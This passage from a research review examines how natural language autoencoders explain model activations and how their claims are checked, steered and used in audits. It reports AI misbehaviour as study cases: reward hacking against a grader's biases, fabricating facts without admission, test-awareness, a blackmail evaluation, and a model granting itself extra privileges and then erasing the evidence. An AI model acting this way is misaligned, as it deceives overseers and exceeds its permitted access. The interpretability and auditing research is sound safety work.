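The instructions to Opus were meant to prevent this. They give almost no credit for vague statements and high credit for claims that are specific and correct. But they also penalize wrong claims heavily, which can outweigh the credit for specific, correct ones. For example, if a wrong specific claim lost twice as many points as a right one gained, and a vague one gained nothing, a specific claim would be worth making only if it was more than two-thirds likely to be right. Most specific claims in the NLAs that researchers have tested are less reliable than that.

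| Reward | Specific and right | Specific and wrong | Vague | Best choice when unsure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AVPO's question grades | Up to 1 | 0 | 0 | Guess |
| Bazzani and Mossing's accuracy reward | High credit | Large penalty | Almost nothing | Be vague |

Neither reward gives an explainer a good reason to mark a guess as "possibly Sejong".

Bazzani and Mossing's solution was to use the accuracy reward only at the end. They trained the NLA for 500 steps without it, then for 50 steps with it. The accuracy of claims about the text improved substantially, and the vagueness score, also from Opus, rose only from 3.2 to 3.6. (Flow-NLA also lowered the share of false claims, without a judge in training.)

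The short final phase is the best evidence so far that training can make an NLA's claims more accurate without making them much vaguer. But it is unclear how much of the gain is new accuracy, because Opus both gave the reward and graded the result, and an NLA can raise its share of correct claims by dropping doubtful ones. Counting the correct specific claims in each explanation before and after the 50 steps would help settle this.

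Vagueness may also have increased only slightly largely because the phase was short. The accuracy reward took 25 steps to reach full strength, which left the NLA 25 more to adapt to it. Vagueness had kept growing when the reward applied for longer, so a developer who wants further gains in accuracy can't simply extend the phase.

### The pull toward restating the source text

The accuracy reward could also change what the explanations are about. Opus can check a quotation against the source text, but it can't check a claim about the target model's inner state. Under its instructions, such claims "earn nothing and cost nothing". But an explanation has at most 150 tokens, so every sentence about a hidden motive leaves less room for sentences that could earn credit. Opus is also instructed to give the lowest score to explanations that are mostly uncheckable, so an explanation entirely about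 a motive could get a 1 even if it was right.

Bazzani and Mossing point out that an NLA could satisfy the reconstruction reward by repeating the source text word for word. Such a copy would contain no false claims about the text, so a reward for avoiding false claims would favor it too.

This matters because the claims a judge can't check may be the most valuable. Bazzani and Mossing mention an audit during the training of Claude Opus 4.8, in which NLAs helped researchers find cases where the model seemed to be reasoning about a grader. Neither the prompt nor the model's output had mentioned grading. A judge with only the text and its continuations could not have confirmed the claim about a grader, and might have called it invented.

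The continuations offer some protection. If a model plans to end a line with "rabbit", the word will probably appear in some of them, and the NLA gets credit for predicting it. The NLA gets no such credit for describing a plan that the model never puts into words.

After the 50 steps of training, the NLA was worse at mentioning concepts that the researchers had added to the activations. These concepts are not in the source text, so the loss may be a sign that the NLA had learned to stay close to the text. But its ability to reveal secret words, which are also missing from the text, did not clearly drop, so the evidence is mixed. A better test would train the NLA for longer and count how many of its claims concern the model and how many concern the text.

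Captioning researchers reduce vagueness by rewarding coverage as well as accuracy, since a caption that covers more of the picture describes its subject more fully. This works poorly for activation explainers, because an explainer that covers more of the source text may only be copying it, as AVPO's inverter does by design. A more suitable coverage reward would use questions about things the target model has worked out but not yet written. Bauer and colleagues already write such questions from the later parts of a model's reasoning, but they use them to train oracles, not to reward NLAs.

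## Checking claims that the source text cannot settle

Even a well-trained explainer will make some false claims, so someone has to catch them afterwards. Captioning researchers can check a finished caption against the picture.

### Correcting captions with an object detector

Yin, Fu and colleagues (2023), in *Woodpecker*, correct a caption in five steps:

1. GPT-3.5 lists the main objects in the caption.
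2. It writes questions about them, such as whether there is a dog and what color it is.
3. An object detector finds and counts the objects, and a separate question-answering model handles the other questions.
4. The system turns the answers into short statements. It uses a fixed template for whether an object is present ("There is no dog") and another model for details such as color.
5. GPT-3.5 rewrites the caption to match, and adds each object's coordinates so that a reader can find it.

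They also applied this to four models' answers on POPE, using 50 images with six questions each. These are the results for the random questions, before and after correction:

| Model | Accuracy | Recall |
|---|---|---|
| LLaVA | 86.0% → 87.7% | 84.0% → 78.7% |
| Otter | 72.3% → 86.7% | 91.3% → 78.7% |
| mPLUG-Owl | 62.0% → 86.3% | 94.7% → 78.0% |
| MiniGPT-4 | 54.7% → 85.3% | 34.7% → 77.3% |

All four models ended up with nearly the same scores, regardless of their starting scores. The corrected answers therefore mostly reflect the detector, which seems to miss about a fifth of the objects that are present. LLaVA, which started with the best scores, gained only five right answers out of 300.

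The detector helps because it examines the picture itself and makes different mistakes from the captioner. A checker can likewise use the source text to test an activation explainer's claims about that text. It could easily remove the mention of a royal chronicle, for example, because the passage on Korean records never mentioned one. But the text can't show whether the target model planned a rhyme, suspected it was being tested or wanted to hide something, and auditors care most about those claims.

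### Do errors about the text carry over to motives?

If 75% of an NLA's checkable claims are false, it isn't obvious whether an auditor should expect its claims about motives to be false as often.

One reason to expect this is that the same verbalizer generates both the checkable and the uncheckable claims, with the same prior and the same reward. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues consider it natural to worry about the uncheckable claims when the checkable ones can't be taken literally. The verbalizer was also trained on plenty of writing about deceptive AI, so it may overreport deception, much as Gemini 3 Pro overreported disease in nonexistent medical images.

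An activation may contain little about a name from several sentences ago and a lot about what the model will do next, so a verbalizer could be bad at names and good at plans. In *Understanding Confabulation and Rethinking Reconstruction in Activation Explanations*, a judge used the explanations to predict whether the target model would answer a request, refuse it or ask for clarification. With Anthropic's released NLAs, the judge's F1, averaged over the three outcomes, was between 65% and 84%. The NLA with the most false claims (an assertion risk of 93%) scored 83%, while one with an assertion risk of 76% scored lowest. This is only weak evidence about motives, because an explanation that gets the topic right may be enough to predict a refusal.

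In a more direct comparison, Bazzani and Mossing gave Qwen3-8B 30 multiple-choice questions with a black square next to each right answer, then one with the square next to a wrong answer. When Qwen got the last question wrong, a judge tried to tell from the NLA's explanation whether the square had caused the error. Rewarding the NLA for accurate claims made it substantially more accurate about the text but no better on this test, perhaps because the activation doesn't contain that information.

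The overall error rate is a reason for caution, but there is no good reason to assume the same rate applies to claims about motives. An auditor would learn more from the false alarm rate for the specific kind of claim being checked. Suppose an NLA mentions deception in 60% of deceptive transcripts and 1% of honest ones. If one transcript in 1,000 is deceptive, only about 6% of the transcripts it flags will be deceptive.

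### Comparing explanations with other tools

Researchers can also check an NLA against a different method of reading activations, such as a sparse autoencoder. This network breaks an activation into a few active "features" from a large learned set. People or models label each feature by looking at the texts that activate it most.

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that these features generally agreed well with NLA explanations. But the explanations were often more specific than the features, which makes agreement hard to measure. For example, a feature for Korean history would support an explanation equally well whether it named the right king or the wrong one. So agreement mostly confirms an explanation's themes, which are already its most reliable part.

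Lack of agreement doesn't prove much either. In the model trained to exploit a grader's biases, the sparse autoencoder had features for individual biases, such as adding chocolate to recipes, but none for the idea of exploiting them. That idea was the model's real motive, and it did appear in the NLA's explanation.

An attribution graph also estimates how much each feature contributed to a particular output. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues made one for the case where a rigged tool returned 492 and Claude Opus 4.6 reported the correct answer, 491. Features for numbers ending in 91 were active while the model was still reading the question, and they outweighed the feature for the tool's result. This supports the NLA's account that the model had worked out the answer in advance, but it doesn't confirm the references to deception in the same explanations.

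### Steering with an edited explanation

If an explanation correctly describes a plan, changing the description should allow researchers to change the plan. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues tried this on the couplet about the carrot, and their edit from "rabbit" to "mouse" worked about half the time. They also replaced "habit" with "house" and "carrots" with "cheese", then ran the original explanation z and the edited one z′ through the reconstructor AR, and added the difference to the activation h at the line break:

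Δ = AR(z′) − AR(z)

h′ = h + α · ‖h‖ · Δ / ‖Δ‖

The number α sets the strength of the change. When α was 0.5 or more, "rabbit" disappeared, but fewer than 80% of the model's lines ended in "mouse" or "house", and some became garbled phrases such as "a mouse in a house of a cat".

Replacing the activation entirely with the edited version had no effect on Opus 4.6. The same replacement worked consistently on Claude Haiku 3.5, with an NLA trained at the layer where earlier research had located the rhyme plan. So a failed edit may just mean the plan is easier to change at another layer.

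An edit might also succeed just because the edited text contains the word "mouse", which makes the model more likely to write about mice. To rule this out, Fraser-Taliente and colleagues ran a second experiment in which the edit didn't mention the expected output. The system prompt contained a formula that rewarded even numbers, and the user asked Opus 4.6 for an odd number. The model almost always gave an even number and never mentioned the reward.

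The researchers changed "rewarded" to "penalized" in the explanations at the end of the formula and steered the model with the difference. The model then gave odd numbers more often, and steering in a random direction had less effect. But small changes to the prompt also affected whether the model chose odd or even numbers, and the experiment didn't seem to replicate on Anthropic's public API.

Šekrst and Geld accept that the edited state influences the choice, but they don't accept that it must be a belief about rewards. They suggest that the added vector may work like a prompt saying that even numbers are penalized. The state could then be a belief, a representation of the instructions or a tendency toward certain outputs, and steering would have the same effect in each case.

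Another useful control would add the same vector at a position where the explanation doesn't mention the reward. If the vector worked equally well there, the experiment would show that the reconstructor can produce effective steering vectors, but not that the original explanation was right about what the model represented at the original position.

### Does the model think it is in a test?

A model that suspects it is being tested may behave better than it would in real use. Nobody can observe this suspicion directly, so Fraser-Taliente and colleagues changed conditions that should affect it and checked whether the NLA's explanations changed accordingly. They again counted an Opus 4.6 transcript as showing suspicion if any of 50 explanations, taken at random positions, referred to a test. The model that graded the explanations agreed with human graders on 97% of 186 examples.

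| Change | Expected effect on mentions of a test | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Use evaluations instead of real conversations | More | Over 5% of transcripts in 10 of 16 evaluations, compared with 4% of ordinary coding transcripts |
| Steer the model toward or away from awareness of a test | More or fewer | As expected in all six evaluations |
| Rewrite prompts to look more realistic | Fewer | Equal or fewer in all 11 evaluations, with several differences within noise |

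In seven of the ten evaluations above 5%, the model never wrote that it suspected a test. But the 4% comparison figure comes from 2 transcripts out of 50, so the true rate could plausibly be from about 0.5% to 14%. An evaluation only slightly above 5% is therefore not clearly different from ordinary use.

The NLA also missed some cases where the model wrote down its suspicion. In one evaluation, the model learns that an engineer who is about to replace it is having an affair, which gives it a chance to blackmail him. The NLA's explanations revealed suspicion in fewer of these transcripts than the model's own words did. This is partly because 50 positions cover little of a long response, but the suspicion was missing even from explanations at positions right next to where the model wrote it.

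Šekrst and Geld object that the NLA may be detecting an artificial-looking prompt or the format of a benchmark rather than a belief, and this objection applies to all three changes. For example, one of the realistic rewrites turned a multiple-choice chemistry question into a message from someone who had just made the compound in a lab. The new version looks less like a test, but it also no longer reads like an exam question.

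The steering experiment answers this objection better. Its steering vector came from comparing a prompt stating that the model was in a test with a similar control prompt, so the vector probably has more to do with testing than with formatting. But the result shows only that the NLA can detect this state when researchers add it, and a different state could lead to the same words in ordinary transcripts.

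Real conversations that look like tests would help separate the two possibilities. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues included some user traffic that Anthropic had flagged as harmful or as jailbreak attempts, which can resemble safety evaluations. This traffic had a low rate of test mentions, which counts somewhat against the objection. A stronger check would use exam questions that real students pasted into a chat, along with natural-looking prompts that state they are part of a test.

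### Fabrications that researchers can confirm

Researchers can avoid some of this uncertainty by studying behavior they can confirm. Bazzani and Mossing wrote 62 office tasks that were impossible to complete, for instance because a necessary tool was broken. They kept the cases where Qwen3-8B reliably made up the missing fact and didn't admit it. A judge checked whether the NLA's explanations indicated that the fact was invented, for example by mentioning "mock license records".

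The test raised a false alarm on about 1% of explanations from transcripts without a fabrication. Auditors need specific rates like this, but the results varied so much between NLAs trained with different random seeds that Bazzani and Mossing didn't use the test to compare training methods.

The test also doesn't fully establish that Qwen knew it was making something up. An explainer might call an invented license number "mock" just because it looks like placeholder data. It would help to include real records that look like placeholders, and cases where the model reports that the tool is broken.

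### Predicting the effect of a prompt edit

A claim about why a model did something should help predict what it would do if the supposed cause were gone. Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026) used this idea in *Would this change your answer?* to test interpretability tools on behavior that researchers had not planted.

Their system, CHIVE, looks for unexpected behavior in responses to prompts that mostly come from real users. An investigator model then edits each prompt to find the cause, and samples 30 responses to every version. In one case, Gemma-3-27B misread a function called randomNum(max, min), claiming that randomNum(10, 2) returns numbers from 2 to 9 when the real range is 2 to 11. The error appeared in 26 of 30 responses to the original prompt but in only 1 of 30 after the investigator renamed the parameters "a" and "b", so the original names had apparently misled the model.

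Each test item describes an edit, and a predictor model estimates the probability that the edit would change how often the behavior occurs by at least 30 percentage points. To keep the right answers clear, Karvonen and colleagues used only edits that had changed the rate by at least 50 points or at most 15. The predictor always saw the transcript, and in some runs it could also use an interpretability tool up to five times. The table shows AUC on 1,294 items about Gemma-3-27B.

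| Predictor | Transcript only | With Activation Oracle | With NLA | With sparse autoencoder |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 0.814 | 0.810 | 0.808 | 0.812 |
| GPT-5.5 | 0.819 | 0.810 | 0.812 | 0.809 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0.793 | 0.784 | 0.654 | 0.746 |

No tool improved any predictor's score, and the NLA made Gemini much worse. Allowing more tool calls or showing more positions didn't help, and neither did an overnight search by Claude Fable 5 for better prompts and settings. The results for Qwen3-8B were similar.

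The explanations usually described both the edited part of the prompt and the behavior, but only 3 of the 479 items where the edit mattered had an explanation that stated the causal link between them. Weaker clues appeared in 47% of the items where the edit mattered, but also in 30% of those where it made no difference. Most of these clues repeated what the predictor could already see in the transcript.

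The NLA also made Opus 4.8 more likely to predict that an edit would have no effect. Opus's accuracy fell from 73% to 63% on edits that mattered and rose from 74% to 81% on those that didn't. In one example that suggests why, Gemma had recommended MiniLM for a chatbot, although MiniLM can't generate text. The explanations didn't mention this limitation, so Opus correctly predicted that adding a reminder about natural-language replies was unlikely to change the recommendation.

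In the other example, a headline about a TV star who "gave the crew more than expected" led Gemma to write a story about charity. The explanation at "Crew" mentioned only a 1960s TV show, so the prediction was that changing the word to "Fans" wouldn't matter, but the charity story disappeared. The predictor treated a missing detail as evidence in both cases, but NLAs leave out too much for this to be reliable.

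An explanation can still help a weaker reader. Bazzani and Mossing asked Qwen3-8B to infer a blogger's age group, the period of a book and an essay writer's native language. For almost every wording of the questions, Qwen did better with NLA explanations of its own activations than with the text itself. But Opus 4.8 was much more accurate than Qwen from the text alone, so an NLA has less to add when the reader is a strong model.

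### Why NLAs helped in an audit

NLAs did help when researchers had planted the motive. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues had an auditing agent, built on Claude Sonnet 4.6, investigate the Haiku 3.5 variant that exploits a grader's biases. To succeed, the agent had to show that the model knew its odd habits matched documented biases of the grader. Agents with an NLA could do this without the training data, which agents with earlier tools could not do reliably. Sparse autoencoders didn't reliably help in any setup.

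In a typical successful audit, the agent got the model to put chocolate in a recipe and then found an explanation that mentioned known biases of the grader. The NLA helped agents connect the habits to a motive, but it didn't significantly increase the number of habits they found. It also didn't help when agents could search just the pretraining documents, because a search for "reward model" led almost directly to the answer.

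The grading may have favored the NLA somewhat. The researchers thought the original rubric gave too little credit for evidence from inside the model, so they added a clause to reward it. That change is reasonable for this task, but it helps tools that produce such evidence.

Karvonen and colleagues attribute the contrast with CHIVE to whether the prompt contains the answer. A planted motive stands out in explanations because the prompt doesn't mention it. In CHIVE, the cause is already in the prompt, and the difficulty is telling which of the prompt's many details mattered. An NLA can reveal an unexpected idea without showing what effect it had.

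Karvonen and colleagues also question how much NLAs contributed to the best-known case studies. They described four behaviors from Fraser-Taliente and colleagues' paper, including the Russian answer to an English prompt, to Claude Opus 4.1 and 4.5 and asked for five possible causes each time. For every model and behavior, the cause reported in the paper was among the first three guesses in at least 6 of 10 attempts. But Karvonen and colleagues already knew the causes when they wrote the descriptions, so they may have unintentionally included the most relevant details.

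Auditors often make claims about what a model believed, and CHIVE doesn't test those claims directly. For example, an early version of Claude Mythos Preview found a way to give itself extra privileges and then removed the evidence. As Bazzani and Mossing recount, the NLA explanations described the cleanup as an attempt to avoid detection. In their blog post, Karvonen and colleagues argue that such claims often imply a prediction. Here, the prediction would be that the model would have left the evidence in place if it had not feared discovery. They recommend treating causal claims from these tools as suggestive until an experiment confirms them, and separating what the tool revealed from what a reader could learn from the transcript.

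### Training the target model to be easier to check

All of these checks leave the target model unchanged. *Train the Model, Not the Reader* (Dingeto, 2026) instead changes the target model so that a simple classifier can read chosen information from its activations.

Dingeto first tested whether an NLA's reconstructor could serve as the checker. He changed 1,517 specific claims from a released NLA to false alternatives, one at a time. Only about 2% of the changes noticeably worsened the reconstruction. This is a lower bound, because the method also missed most cases of a topic known to be in the activation. But the reconstructor is poor at detecting individual false claims, as the claim-deletion test had already suggested.

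Dingeto's alternative, RECAP, adds small linear classifiers while the target model is training. They read one layer and predict facts with known answers, such as which of 64 chosen words appeared in the recent text. The target model then minimizes

total loss = prediction loss + w · classifier loss

where w sets how much the classifiers matter. To avoid relying on classifiers that had trained alongside the model, Dingeto always measured the result with newly trained ones.

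On Pythia-160M, a small open model, the new classifiers detected the chosen words with an AUC of at least 0.95, compared with about 0.8 without RECAP. The modification made ordinary next-word prediction substantially worse for 512 words, but its effect for 64 words was too small to distinguish from zero. When an NLA was trained on the modified model, 44% of the words it named were actually present, compared with 6% for the original model.

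More than half of the words the NLA named were still wrong, so the main benefit is that a classifier can now detect them. The classifier ranked the NLA's true claims above its false ones with an AUC of 0.965, compared with 0.823 without RECAP. Dingeto also replaced true words in explanations with false ones, choosing replacements that kept the reconstruction score as high as possible. The classifier still detected these replacements with an AUC of 0.95 on the modified model, but did no better than chance on the original.

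This gives explainers something like Woodpecker's detector, but only for information a developer chose in advance. RECAP gave no advantage on words outside the chosen set. It also can't be added to a finished model without further training, and its effect fades within a few hundred steps of later fine-tuning unless the classifiers stay in place.

Using it for motives would be much harder than using it for words. A program can check whether a word appeared in the text, but a developer would need examples where the motive is known to train a classifier for "the model wants to mislead the user". Models with planted motives could supply some, though CHIVE suggests that results from planted behavior may not carry over to natural behavior.

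A classifier also can't show whether the model acts on the information the classifier detects. When Dingeto replaced the activations that contained the chosen words, the model's behavior barely changed. So even a reliable detector for thoughts of deception wouldn't show whether those thoughts influenced what the model did.
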